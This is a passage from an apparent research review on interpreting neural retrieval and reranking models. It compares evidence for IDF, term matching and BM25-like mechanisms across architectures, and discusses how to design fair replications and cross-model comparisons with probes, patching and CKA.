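The published cosines are well short of that. A cosine of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees, whereas the angles of two documents with cosines of 0.82 and 0.80 to a query differ by only 2 degrees. Errors of this size still allow picking one text out of thousands, but they may be too large for ordering ten good candidates. A test for retrieval would involve translating queries and documents and comparing the resulting rankings with the target model's own.

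Even identical rankings would not show that two encoders compute them in the same way, because the translator takes only the final vectors as input. Encoders trained on similar data in the same language can be expected to place similar texts close together, even if different internal components produce the vectors.

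## Which ranking features recur across architectures?

Nobody has matched sparse-autoencoder features between retrievers, so comparisons across architectures have to use quantities that researchers named in advance, such as term frequency and IDF. The table lists the strongest kind of evidence for seven of them.

"Behaviour" means researchers compared only scores or rankings. "Probe" also covers simple correlations, such as between attention and IDF, and "causal test" covers ablation, patching and editing. "Built in" means the design supplies the feature, and "not tested" means none of the studies discussed here looked for it. The last column covers older neural rankers such as DRMM and MatchPyramid, which compare word vectors without a transformer.

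| Feature | Bi-encoder | Late interaction | Learned sparse | Cross-encoder | LLM reranker | Non-transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-term matching | Causal test | Probe | Behaviour | Causal test | Probe | Built in |
| Saturation | Behaviour, in filtered data | Built in | Not tested | Probe | Not tested | Not tested |
| IDF | Behaviour | Causal test, at the scoring step | Behaviour | Causal test | Probe, mixed results | Built in, in some |
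| Document length | Causal test, unclear result | Not tested | Behaviour | Probe, contradictory | Probe, mixed results | Behaviour |
| Semantic matching | Causal test, on the output vector | Probe | Not tested | Causal test | Probe | Built in |
| Late gathering in [CLS] | Causal test | Does not apply | Does not apply | Causal test | Causal test, at the last token | Does not apply |
| Overall BM25-like score | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Causal test of its parts | Probe, not found | Not tested |

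Most of the causal entries come from two small BERT-type models, TAS-B and MiniLM. Each cell also covers at most a handful of trained models, so it is weak evidence about the architecture as a whole.

### Matching query words

Query-word matching has better evidence than any other recurring feature. TAS-B and MiniLM both have attention heads that link a word to its copies, and researchers can use probes to recover the number of query words found in a document from four LLM rerankers. ColBERT is easier to study because its score adds up one value per query token, so researchers can read the matches directly.

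*A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2020) compared how much a query word adds to the score when its best match in the document is the same word and when it is a different word. The gap was larger for rarer words, with a correlation of 0.667 between gap and IDF. In the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the gap was 0.11 for "of" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". BERT already showed this pattern before it was trained for ranking, and the training strengthened it for rare words.

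*An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) found the same preference for important words and exact matches in ColBERT and COIL, a related model that can match only identical tokens. ColBERT can match any document token, but it gives much higher scores to tokens that also occur in the query.

Comparing retrievers that have no internal parts in common requires a test of their results. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, used the Robertson–Sparck Jones (RSJ) weight, which is high for words that separate relevant documents from the rest:

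RSJ(t) = log { p(t|R) × [1 − p(t|N)] / ([1 − p(t|R)] × p(t|N)) }

Here p(t|R) is the share of relevant documents that contain the word t, and p(t|N) is the share of all other documents that do. They computed the weight once from human relevance judgments and once by treating a retriever's top 100 results as the relevant documents. If "snowfall" is in 80% of the relevant documents and 1% of the others, its weight is log 396, or about 6.0. If only half of a retriever's top 100 contain the word, the second weight is log 99, or about 4.6, so the retriever underestimates the word's weight by 1.4.

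| Average difference in RSJ weight | In-domain (TREC Deep Learning) | Out-of-domain (TREC-Covid and FiQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bi-encoder | −0.26 | −0.38 |
| TAS-B | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| ColBERT | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| SPLADE | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| BM25 | – | 0.83 |

Both bi-encoders retrieve too few documents containing the query words, while ColBERT and SPLADE retrieve slightly too many. But in-domain, TAS-B is closer to ColBERT than to the other bi-encoder, so training seems to matter at least as much as architecture here. Large errors can also average out to near zero. For "legionella", the weight from the human judgments was 14.85, compared with 15.08 for BM25, 13.65 for ColBERT, 13.42 for SPLADE and 10.63 for the standard bi-encoder.

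### IDF

Probes find inverse document frequency (IDF) in almost every model, including models not trained for ranking. In *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained a linear probe to predict each query token's IDF from its vector. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.97 for BERT's input embeddings, 0.95 and 0.78 for the older GloVe and Word2Vec word vectors, and 0.04 for random vectors. We should therefore expect a probe to find IDF in any ranker built on pretrained word vectors, and finding it in a new one is weak evidence of what the model learned from ranking.

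Training for ranking raised the correlation in BERT's last layer from 0.80 to 0.82 in a fine-tuned ColBERT and to 0.90 in a ColBERT trained by a lighter method called prefix-tuning. The attention from [CLS] in that layer changed more. Before this training, no head's attention had a correlation above 0.08 with IDF. Afterwards, two heads were above 0.4 in both versions of ColBERT, while most of the others favoured common words more strongly than before.

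Attention to rare words rose in the middle layers of RankLlama during fine-tuning, and MiniLM also has heads that attend more to rare words. This recurrence is more interesting than the presence of IDF alone, though in ColBERT the [CLS] vector is only one of several that contribute to the score. Choi and colleagues tried to make IDF easier to read from the upper layers during training, but this did not improve ranking.

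Formal and colleagues came closer to a causal test in ColBERT. They dropped one word's contribution from the sum and compared the new ranking with the old. Dropping rarer words tended to change the ranking more (the similarity between the two rankings had a correlation of −0.4 with IDF), although the relationship was less direct for IDF above 8.

Their analysis of the vectors suggests a reason. A rare word's vector points in nearly the same direction in every context, while a common word's vector changes with the surrounding words. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the word "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the documents. A common word can therefore have a close match in many documents and does little to separate them, whereas a rare word has a close match mainly in documents that contain it. ColBERT could weight words much as IDF does without multiplying by IDF. Lu and colleagues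 propose that MiniLM does multiply by it, so the two models may share the effect but produce it differently.

Neural retrievers have trouble with words they rarely saw in training. In the RSJ comparison, all of them underestimated important words more when the words occurred in fewer than ten training queries, though only 42 important words were this rare. Out of domain, they also underestimated words that were at least five times as common in the new collection as in MS MARCO. Formal and colleagues suggest that the models learned a term importance specific to MS MARCO. But a stored IDF weight alone would make the models overestimate these words, because it would reflect their lower frequency in MS MARCO. Poor matching of unfamiliar words is a more likely cause.

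Chowdhury and colleagues argue that RankLlama also fails to match unfamiliar words. Their evidence is that the 13b model loses some features outside MS MARCO, but those features are passage length and word counts, and losing them does not show that the model fails to match unfamiliar words.

### Saturation, length and related words

Saturation, where each repeat of a word adds less to the score, may recur in every architecture without being a learned feature. ColBERT takes only the best match for each query token, so a second copy of a word can add to the score only by changing the context of other tokens. In MiniLM, saturation comes from attention, so finding it in both models would not be evidence of a common mechanism.

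No architecture shows a clear correction for document length. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) compared neural rankers with BM25 and reported that length had a limited effect on the neural scores. Adding relevant text to the end of a document often lowered its score, while adding irrelevant text could raise it. MS MARCO passages are short and similar in length, which may give models little variation from which to learn a length correction.

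That reason does not apply to the rankers in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2021), which learned from full news articles. The study tested how well 20 axioms could predict which of two documents a ranker placed higher. For pairs with a moderate difference in score, the length axiom LNC1 was among the three most useful for the classical formulas BM25, TF-IDF and PL2, but not for the non-transformer neural rankers DRMM, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM.

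The row for semantic matching may combine three features, since a ranker could have any one of them without the other two. MiniLM's heads compare words largely out of context. ColBERT uses context, and for the query "when did family feud come out?", 97% of the matches for "come" were words that aren't in the query, such as "released" and "july". Chowdhury and colleagues probed the LLM rerankers for the similarity of whole texts, measured by the cosine between BERT or T5 embeddings of the query and the passage. The best fits had an R² of 0.7 in RankLlama2-7b and 0.82 in the 13b model.

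### Late gathering in [CLS]

Causal tests support the idea that the relevance signal gathers at [CLS] in late layers, both in TAS-B and in the three cross-encoders that Vast and colleagues compared. Chat models show something similar at the last token. The design of these models guarantees that the signal reaches those positions eventually, so only the timing is informative. "Late" describes the BERT-type models better than the language model, because the signal reaches [CLS] in the last two of TAS-B's six layers but appears at the last token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about layer 15 of 32.

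### What behavioural tests add

Behavioural tests are useful for comparing architectures because they work on any ranker, but their results depend heavily on which documents researchers choose. In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2022) turned nine axioms into tests on pairs and triplets of real web documents. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found that it followed none of the axioms, though it still ranked 40% better than query likelihood, a classical word-matching method.

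They conclude that the axioms may not suit large collections and that the field needs different ones. The test documents could also explain the result. To find enough pairs, the researchers had to relax the axioms, so their TFC1 test accepts any two documents of roughly equal length in which one has more occurrences of the query words. The documents may differ in every other way, and the one with fewer occurrences may be the better answer. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a single word to an existing document, though this made the text less natural.

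Völske and colleagues applied the same axioms to classical ranking formulas, which gives a baseline for judging such failures. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier, to use the preferences of the 20 axioms to predict which of two documents a ranker would put first. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranker | Share of pairs predicted correctly | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.75 | Robust04 |
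| TF-IDF | 0.66 | Robust04 |
| PACRR-DRMM | 0.72 | Robust04 |
| DRMM | 0.68 | Robust04 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.67 | Robust04 |
| BM25 | 0.64 | MS MARCO |
| TF-IDF | 0.60 | MS MARCO |
| BERT-3S | 0.61 | MS MARCO |
| DAI-MaxP | 0.59 | MS MARCO |

On MS MARCO, the axioms predict the choices of two BERT-based rankers, BERT-3S and DAI-MaxP, about as well as they predict TF-IDF's. They predict BM25's choices only 64% of the time, even though BM25 is computed from the quantities that many of the axioms describe. A low figure for a BERT ranker is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't compute something like BM25.

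MacAvaney and colleagues give the clearest behavioural evidence that architecture matters. Their BERT cross-encoder and EPIC, a model that represents texts by weights on vocabulary words, started from the same pretrained BERT and were trained on the same collection. Most of the rankers scored a document containing the query's own text above documents that elaborate on it, but EPIC did not. Shuffling a document's words consistently lowered its score in the rankers based on BERT and T5. BM25 ignores word order, so word matching alone cannot fully explain how these rankers score documents.

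### The same score from two circuits

A ranker's behaviour can also suggest a mechanism that it does not have. PL2 counts only exact matches, yet two versions of the semantic axiom STMC1 were among the three best predictors of its choices when the difference in score was large. Völske and colleagues suggest that documents with related words also tend to have the word counts that PL2 scores highly.

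Evidence that two rankers encode the same information doesn't show that they use the same features. Suppose the query words "average", "snowfall" and "nyc" have IDF values of 2, 5 and 4, and a document contains them once, twice and once. Ranker A stores a count at each query word, multiplies it by the word's IDF and sums the results: 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16. Ranker B stores no counts. It writes the IDF value at every document token that matches a query word and sums these values: 2 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 16.

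A and B give the same score to every possible document, and a probe would find IDF in both, but interventions can distinguish them. Changing the stored count for "snowfall" from 2 to 3 raises A's score by 5, while B stores no such count. Erasing the value at the second "snowfall" lowers B's score by 5 but doesn't affect A's score once the count is stored.

### Do the BM25 findings conflict?

Lu and colleagues concluded from path patching and a fitted regression that MiniLM computes a semantic BM25. Chowdhury and colleagues used linear probes and found no BM25 score in LLM rerankers. There are at least four ways both results could be correct.

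A ranker may form the sum only at the output. BM25 has no total until it has added up the query words' scores, and an LLM reranker may have none until the last token, where the score is read. The probes used an average over all tokens, so in an 80-token input the last token is only 1/80 of that average, and a total stored there could easily be lost.

The computation may also be semantic rather than literal. MiniLM's own scores follow BM25 only loosely, so a probe for literal BM25 might fail in MiniLM as well. The LLM results also suggest this. In RankLlama2-7b, BERT embedding similarity was fairly easy to read, while TF-IDF cosine similarity had the worst fit of the five traditional similarity scores the study tried.

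Architecture could matter too. MiniLM gathers matches at the query tokens, but RankLlama's query tokens cannot attend to the passage. RankLlama's matches must therefore be stored at the passage tokens or the last token, as in ranker B, so its circuit must differ from MiniLM's even if both compute the same total.

Finally, a probe tests for one exact number, while path patching is used to find components that pass on the effect of an added word, whatever formula those components help compute. The IDF part of the probed number here came from just 100 retrieved passages per query.

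Running the same probes on both models would separate these explanations. Researchers would probe for literal BM25 and for a soft version that also counts related words, with IDF computed over the whole collection. They would run each probe on activations averaged over tokens and again on activations at the scoring token, which is [CLS] in MiniLM and the last token in RankLlama.

| Explanation | Expected in MiniLM | Expected in RankLlama |
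|---|---|---|
| The sum forms only at the output | Literal BM25 readable at [CLS] but not from the average | Literal BM25 readable at the last token but not from the average |
| The computation is semantic | Only soft BM25 readable | Only soft BM25 readable |
| The architectures differ | Soft BM25 readable | Neither version readable at any position |
| The methods differ | Neither version readable, despite the patching results | Neither version readable, but path patching finds a similar circuit |

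More than one explanation may be correct. The semantic one has the most direct support so far, but the averaging and the unusual IDF values might explain the failed probe without it.

As a control, the experiment also needs to probe for the ranker's own score. RankLlama computes that score by applying a linear layer to the last token's final vector, so a linear probe on that vector should recover it, but a probe on the averaged vectors may not. If the probe on the averaged vectors can't recover a score the model is known to compute, its failure to find BM25 is little evidence that the model doesn't compute BM25.

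## What tasks, data and training must be matched in a replication?

Running the same probes on MiniLM and RankLlama compares them fairly only if the test texts suit both models equally. The existing diagnostic data favour TAS-B because Chen and colleagues kept the 100 queries to which it reacted most. Lu and colleagues built their MiniLM tests on the same data.

### How selection creates or hides a difference

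Selecting queries that produce strong responses helps locate a mechanism in one model, but it causes problems when the same queries are used to compare models. Suppose three rankers, A, B and C, score documents on a common scale, and a researcher appends a query word to the documents for each of six queries. The average score gains below are invented.

| Query | Gain in A | Gain in B | Gain in C |
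|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Average, all six | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Average, queries 1 and 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Over all six queries, A and B respond equally and C responds twice as much. If the researcher keeps only the two queries with the largest gains in A, A seems three times as responsive as B and as responsive as C. Keeping the two with the largest gains in B, queries 3 and 4, would make B seem more responsive than A.

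Chance makes this worse because Chen and colleagues drew the query word at random, so a query could reach the top 100 only if the draw happened to pick a word that matters to TAS-B. A second draw for the same 100 queries would probably give a smaller average change. MiniLM's scores weren't used in the selection, so its results aren't inflated in this way, but they still come from words that TAS-B weights unusually heavily. Most of those words should be rare, as Chen and colleagues intended, which leaves few common words for testing whether a ranker's response grows with IDF.

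The documents may also be a selected sample. TAS-B probably retrieved the 100 documents for each query, since the paper names no other retriever. If so, the data exclude any document that MiniLM would rank highly but TAS-B did not retrieve.

The pairs for semantic matching, by contrast, favor MiniLM. According to the first version of the MiniLM study, Lu and colleagues chose each related word by its similarity in MiniLM's own embeddings. "Toronto" may be the closest word to "Quebec" for MiniLM but not for another ranker, which could then seem worse at semantic matching. Choosing the words with a thesaurus, or with an embedding model outside the comparison, would be more neutral.

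### Choosing queries independently

The remedy is to choose queries and words by a rule that doesn't use scores from any model under study. The simplest rule is to sample queries at random. To avoid wasting effort on words like "the", researchers can sample equal numbers of words from several bands of IDF, or take only nouns, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They can also pool candidate documents from several retrievers, because BM25 alone would favour documents that share words with the query.

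Before patching, the researchers should report how often each model obeys the axiom on this sample. Savolainen and colleagues point out that the patching setup needs a model that almost always obeys the axiom, and that TAS-B often breaks both TFC1 and LNC1. The rate is also a result in itself, because it can show that two rankers behave differently regardless of what the patching finds. For example, ranker A might prefer the document with the extra query word in 92% of pairs and ranker B in 70%.

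The rate's standard error depends mainly on the number of queries, because documents for the same query tend to give similar results. With one pair from each of 100 queries, a rate of 92% has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 percentage points. With 500 queries, it is 1.2 points.

The researchers can run the patching on the pairs where both rankers behave as expected. If the rankers do so on 92% and 70% of pairs, between 62% and 70% of all pairs qualify. Filtering separately for each ranker would keep more pairs but compare the rankers on different texts. The researchers should still report results on the remaining pairs, as raw score changes, because a mechanism that works only on the easy pairs is a narrower finding.

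### The inserted word and its surroundings

The position of an inserted word matters more in some architectures than in others. In a BERT-type ranker, earlier tokens can attend to a word at the end of the document, but in a left-to-right model such as RankLlama, only the tokens after an inserted word can attend to it. If a comparison only appends words, a limit on attention could therefore look like a missing feature. A replication should test each model with the word at the front, in the middle and at the end.

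A filler such as "a" should have almost no effect on the score, but this may hold in one ranker and not in another. Suppose a document scores 5.0 as written, 4.7 with the filler and 5.2 with an extra query word. The gain measured against the filler version is 0.5, although the query word added only 0.2 to the original score. In a ranker where the filler changes nothing, the measured gain would be 0.2. Scoring the unaltered document as well, and trying several fillers, reveals the problem. It is still necessary to check where the code puts the filler, because its placement caused the error in the TAS-B data.

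Differences between tokenisers also complicate replication. Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, trained cross-encoders from nine pretrained networks. MiniLM, BERT and ELECTRA convert text to lower case before splitting it, while RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 keep capitals. With capitals kept, "Snowfall" at the start of a sentence and "snowfall" at the end of the document have different tokens, so a head that links identical tokens may not connect them.

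A word can also be one token in one model and two in another. The baseline then needs as many filler tokens as the word has in each model, and where the word is split, the researcher has to patch both tokens at once. Keeping only words that are single tokens in every model is easier, but it removes many rare words, for which matching probably matters most. Reporting results separately for whole and split words would keep those rare words in the study.

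Length limits can remove the inserted word. Morand and colleagues cut passages off after 256 tokens. If a researcher appends a word beyond that point, the model receives the same input for the original and edited documents, so there is no difference for patching to trace. Whether a passage exceeds the limit may also depend on the tokeniser.

Appending a query word to a document also makes the text less natural. Chen and colleagues saw no significant difference in a qualitative comparison with more natural insertions, but they studied only TAS-B. Other rankers may penalise broken text more, and that penalty would look like a weaker response to term frequency. Appending an unrelated noun provides an estimate of the penalty. If the unrelated noun "teapot" lowers the score by 0.4 and the query word "snowfall" raises it by 0.1, the query match adds about 0.5. Replacing pronouns with the query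 word, as Lu and colleagues did for TFC2, keeps the grammar intact.

### Scoring, language and collection

A pointwise ranker gives a document the same score whatever else is in the list. A listwise reranker reads several documents in one input, so adding the word "snowfall" to one can also change how it ranks the others. A comparison of the two must give both models the same candidates, run the listwise model on several shuffled input orders, and use a measure based on the final ranking. The word "listwise" also describes training losses, and a cross-encoder trained with a listwise loss still scores one document at a time.

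In their Spanish and Chinese tests, Savolainen and colleagues drew candidates only from documents associated with the queries, not from the whole collection, which could partly explain why no heads stood out. TAS-B was pretrained in English, so a proper replication would also use a ranker trained for the language being tested and first check that it ranks well in that language.

Whether a collection is out-of-domain depends on every step that shaped the model, including checkpoint selection. Morand and colleagues trained on MS MARCO but chose checkpoints by their results on small subsets of 13 BEIR collections, so they describe BEIR as only "semi" out-of-domain. Those 13 include four of the six out-of-domain collections that Vast and colleagues used (FiQA, Natural Questions, TREC-Covid and NFCorpus). If someone repeated Vast and colleagues' domain comparison on Morand and colleagues' checkpoints,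 only BioASQ and Robust04 would be fully out-of-domain.

### Shared ancestry

The small rankers that supply most of the causal evidence are close relatives.

| Ranker | Pretrained network | Relation to BERT | Ranking data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B | DistilBERT | Smaller, distilled version | MS MARCO |
| MiniLM cross-encoder | MiniLM, 12 layers | Same type of network, trained to imitate a teacher's attention | MS MARCO |
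| MonoBERT-base | BERT-base | BERT itself | MS MARCO |
| MonoBERT-large | BERT-large | Larger version with the same pretraining | MS MARCO |

A feature that all four share could have a single origin in BERT's pretraining or in MS MARCO. The readable IDF in BERT's input embeddings, which was there before any training for ranking, is a likely case. Four matching results are then much less than four independent confirmations. If n results have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

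n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent results. Four results with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.8 they are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured ρ for these rankers, so the figures only illustrate how quickly relatedness reduces the evidence. A fifth BERT-type ranker would add little, while one with different pretraining and different ranking data would add much more. Running the same test on each network before its training for ranking would show what it had already learned.

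By contrast, disagreement between related models is informative because their common origin makes it less likely. This makes the differences that Vast and colleagues found at [CLS] interesting, especially with MonoBERT-base as a control.

Models can also be related through their teachers. MarginMSE, one of the losses in the study by Morand and colleagues, trains a ranker to copy the score differences of three teachers, built on BERT-base, BERT-large and ALBERT. An ELECTRA ranker trained this way was pretrained differently from BERT but still learns to rank partly from BERT models.

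### Cross-encoders trained under controlled conditions

Morand and colleagues trained 162 cross-encoders that give replication studies a better starting point than published models with different training histories. They combined nine pretrained networks, or backbones, with six losses and three random seeds. They trained every model on MS MARCO with the same length limits and tested it on the same candidates. The backbones are MiniLM, BERT-base, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTaV3 and four sizes of Ettin, a newer family based on ModernBERT.

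Binary cross-entropy (BCE) constrains the absolute level of the scores, while hinge loss and MarginMSE depend only on the gap between them. Suppose a relevant passage scores 3 and an irrelevant one scores 1. Hinge loss, max[0, 1 − (3 − 1)], is already 0 because the gap is at least 1. BCE is about 1.36, and nearly all of that comes from the irrelevant passage, whose score training would push below zero. MarginMSE compares the gap of 2 with the gap between the teachers' scores, so if that is 5, the loss is (5 − 2)² = 9. Adding 10 to both passages' scores would change only the BCE.

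InfoNCE had the best average rank of the six losses, ahead of MarginMSE. BCE was significantly worse than the other five. The table shows mean NDCG@10 for the larger backbones and MiniLM. LoTTE is a set of search collections that were not used for training or checkpoint selection.

| Backbone | MS MARCO, BCE | MS MARCO, InfoNCE | LoTTE, BCE | LoTTE, InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.441 | 0.469 | 0.486 | 0.521 |
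| BERT-base | 0.434 | 0.465 | 0.485 | 0.505 |
| ELECTRA | 0.447 | 0.477 | 0.518 | 0.548 |
| RoBERTa | 0.428 | 0.461 | 0.501 | 0.537 |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.420 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 0.580 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.550 | 0.575 |

When trained with InfoNCE, the six backbones score within 0.017 of each other on MS MARCO, so a study can compare them at nearly the same ranking quality. Claims that they are statistically equivalent need more care, because the test treats an average difference within 0.05 as equivalent, and five of the six backbones gain less than that on MS MARCO when switched from BCE to InfoNCE.

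A mechanistic study could use these models to separate causes that published checkpoints mix together. BCE and Hinge used the same kind of training triplets, so comparing them isolates the loss. BCE and InfoNCE differ in both loss and negatives, with BCE's negatives drawn from BM25 and InfoNCE's from ColBERTv2, a stronger retriever. In a follow-up, Morand and colleagues trained with Hinge on the harder negatives, and it matched or beat losses that distil the rankings of a large language model. The choice of negatives evidently has a large effect on ranking quality and may affect the mechanism as much.

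The 18 MiniLM rankers would allow a direct test of the BM25-like circuit. They all started from the same pretrained weights, so heads with the same number correspond across models. If the published MiniLM cross-encoder also started from those weights, researchers could check whether its 13 Matching Heads play the same role in models trained with other losses and seeds. Comparing the four Ettin sizes, which have 7 to 22 layers, could show how a mechanism changes with size within one family. The comparison between MiniLM and BERT-base is slightly less controlled, because the smaller models were trained with a larger batch size and a lower learning rate.

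The paper's abstract says all 162 models are released, but a later section says only the best checkpoint for each training strategy will be. A study of seeds requires the full set, so any models that are missing would have to be retrained from the released code and configurations.

### Why random seeds matter

The random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new scoring layer, among other things, so two runs of the same recipe can end with different weights. In the settings that Morand and colleagues adopted, NDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100 had a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.03 for MiniLM and 0.11 for BERT-base. Runs with such similar scores could still rely on different mechanisms.

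A replication needs models trained with several seeds to show whether a difference between two architectures is larger than the variation between seeds. Suppose a patching study finds three important heads in a BERT ranker and five in an ELECTRA ranker. If three BERT rankers that differ only in seed have two, three and six such heads, the seed alone could explain the difference. Savolainen and colleagues fixed the seed of the analysis, which makes a patching run repeatable but doesn't show how results vary between training seeds, because the model stays the same.

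Morand and colleagues varied the seed only in the training for ranking, so all their BERT-base rankers inherited the same pretrained heads. Agreement among these rankers may reflect that inheritance. Testing this requires networks pretrained from different seeds, such as the MultiBERTs, a set of separately pretrained BERT models.

### A design with 12 models

A modest replication could train three bi-encoders and three cross-encoders, one per seed, from each of two backbones, using the same MS MARCO queries, relevant passages and negatives for every model. BERT-base and ELECTRA are a good pair of backbones because both have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, about 110 million parameters and the same kind of tokeniser, but different pretraining.

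InfoNCE suits both types because it works with either a dot product or a cross-encoder's score, and it needs no BERT teacher. The two types may need different learning rates, since a single value could leave one of them poorly trained. The researchers should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each type, with the same tuning budget, and report the ranking quality of all 12 models.

Suppose the outcome is the share of an added word's effect that passes through heads linking repeated words. The values below are invented.

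| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT bi-encoder | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| ELECTRA bi-encoder | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| BERT cross-encoder | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ELECTRA cross-encoder | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The cross-encoders average 0.68 and the bi-encoders 0.45, a difference of 0.23. The two backbones average 0.58 and 0.55, a difference of 0.03. Within the four rows, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.051, so the difference between two averages of six models has a standard error of 0.051 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 0.03. The 95% interval is 0.16 to 0.30 for ranker type and −0.04 to 0.10 for backbone. Ranker type clearly matters here, but the backbone difference could be due to seed variation.

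With one seed per row, the study might have compared the second BERT bi-encoder (0.50) with the first ELECTRA bi-encoder (0.38) and reported a difference of 0.12 between backbones. The full design also shows whether the effect of ranker type depends on the backbone. In this example the effect is nearly the same for both, with a gap between types of 0.24 for BERT and 0.22 for ELECTRA.

Morand and colleagues report that every training run took less than 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor. If bi-encoders take no longer, training all 12 models would need at most 240 hours, and the six cross-encoders may already be available. With three seeds per row, the design can detect only fairly large differences, about 0.07 or more in this example. Two backbones are also too few to represent encoders in general, and both rankers would still have learned from MS MARCO. Repeating the design with other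 training data would require another 12 runs, but it would test the effect of that shared training data, which changing the backbone does not.

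## How can layers, heads and scores be compared between models?

Patching a BERT bi-encoder and an ELECTRA cross-encoder from the 12-model design would give two grids of head effects, each with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. Comparing the grids cell by cell would be meaningless, even though they have the same shape, because a head's number is unrelated to what the head does.

### Why head numbers don't carry over

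An attention block sums the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't affect the result. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in layer 2 of a ranker, along with all their weights, would leave every score unchanged, but an important head labeled 2.3 would now be labeled 2.7. Twelve heads can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, and the random initialization before pretraining determines which order a model gets.

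Head 3.8 has been studied in both TAS-B and MiniLM, but the shared number is a coincidence. In TAS-B, Chen and colleagues described the head as helping to build the relevance signal. In MiniLM, Vast and colleagues found that the head's attention between query and passage is stronger when the passage is not relevant. Even when two rankers start from the same pretrained network, training may have changed what a head does.

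Layer numbers are more meaningful than head numbers because each layer works on the output of the one before it. However, they are hard to compare between models with different numbers of layers.

### Relative depth

Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the number of the last layer, so layer 3 in a model with layers 0 to 5 has a relative depth of 3/5 = 0.6. The four TAS-B heads lie at relative depths between 0 and 0.6, and MiniLM's 13 Matching Heads lie between 0 and 0.73.

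Comparing layers by relative depth assumes that a deeper model stretches every step of the computation by the same factor. The cross-encoder results of Vast and colleagues suggest that different steps stretch by different factors. From MiniLM to MonoBERT-large, the point where blocking attention among document tokens starts to hurt ranking moves from about layer 7 to layer 9, or from a relative depth of 0.64 to 0.39. The last layer at which [CLS] doesn't yet separate relevant from irrelevant passages moves from 7 to 18, or from 0.64 to 0.78.

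Relative depth also can't tell apart the 12 heads of one layer. It can narrow a search, but it can't establish a match.

### Similarity of activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by their activations on the same documents. Let X hold the activations of one model, with a row for each document and a column for each entry of the vector, and let Y hold those of the other model. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

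CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. The two models can have vectors of different lengths, and rotating the axes of either model changes nothing, so CKA avoids the problem of arbitrary numbering. But it can be badly wrong about what matters for ranking. Suppose four documents differ in three unrelated properties:

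| Document | Relevance | Length | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose ranker A stores only relevance, while ranker B stores relevance in the same way and also stores length at three times the size. Then ‖XᵀY‖² is 16, ‖XᵀX‖ is 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 36.2, so CKA is only 0.11. Now suppose both rankers store length at three times the size of a second feature, which is relevance in A and formality in B. CKA is 0.99, although only A has information about relevance.

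*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes raw linear CKA as sensitive to unequal feature scaling and to duplicated or redundant features. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between two otherwise identical representations.

CKA also depends on the number of documents used to compute it. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) gives an extreme case in which two independent clouds of random points have a CKA of 1 because the points within each cloud are all equally dissimilar. For unrelated random vectors with p entries each, measured on n documents, the usual estimate of CKA is about p / (p + n). With 768 entries, this is 0.88 for 100 documents and 0.07 for 10,000. A study that used 100 documents could therefore report a strong match between two unrelated layers.

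CKA can also understate similarity. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular CKA estimator can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when both the inputs and the neurons are samples from a larger set. This is a bigger concern for brain recordings than for rankers, where researchers can read every activation.

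A CKA comparison needs either many more documents than each vector has entries or an estimator that corrects the bias. It also needs a baseline computed after shuffling one model's documents. Even a reliable CKA score, like a probe result, can't show that either ranker uses the information in its vectors.

### Matching by function

The most useful way to match heads is by function, meaning where a head attends, how it affects the score, and which later components receive its output.

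Attention patterns are the easiest to compare. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 in TAS-B attend from a repeated word to its other occurrences, and so do the Matching Heads in MiniLM. But the pattern shows only where a head reads from. Separate weights determine what it copies, so two heads with identical patterns can write different information.

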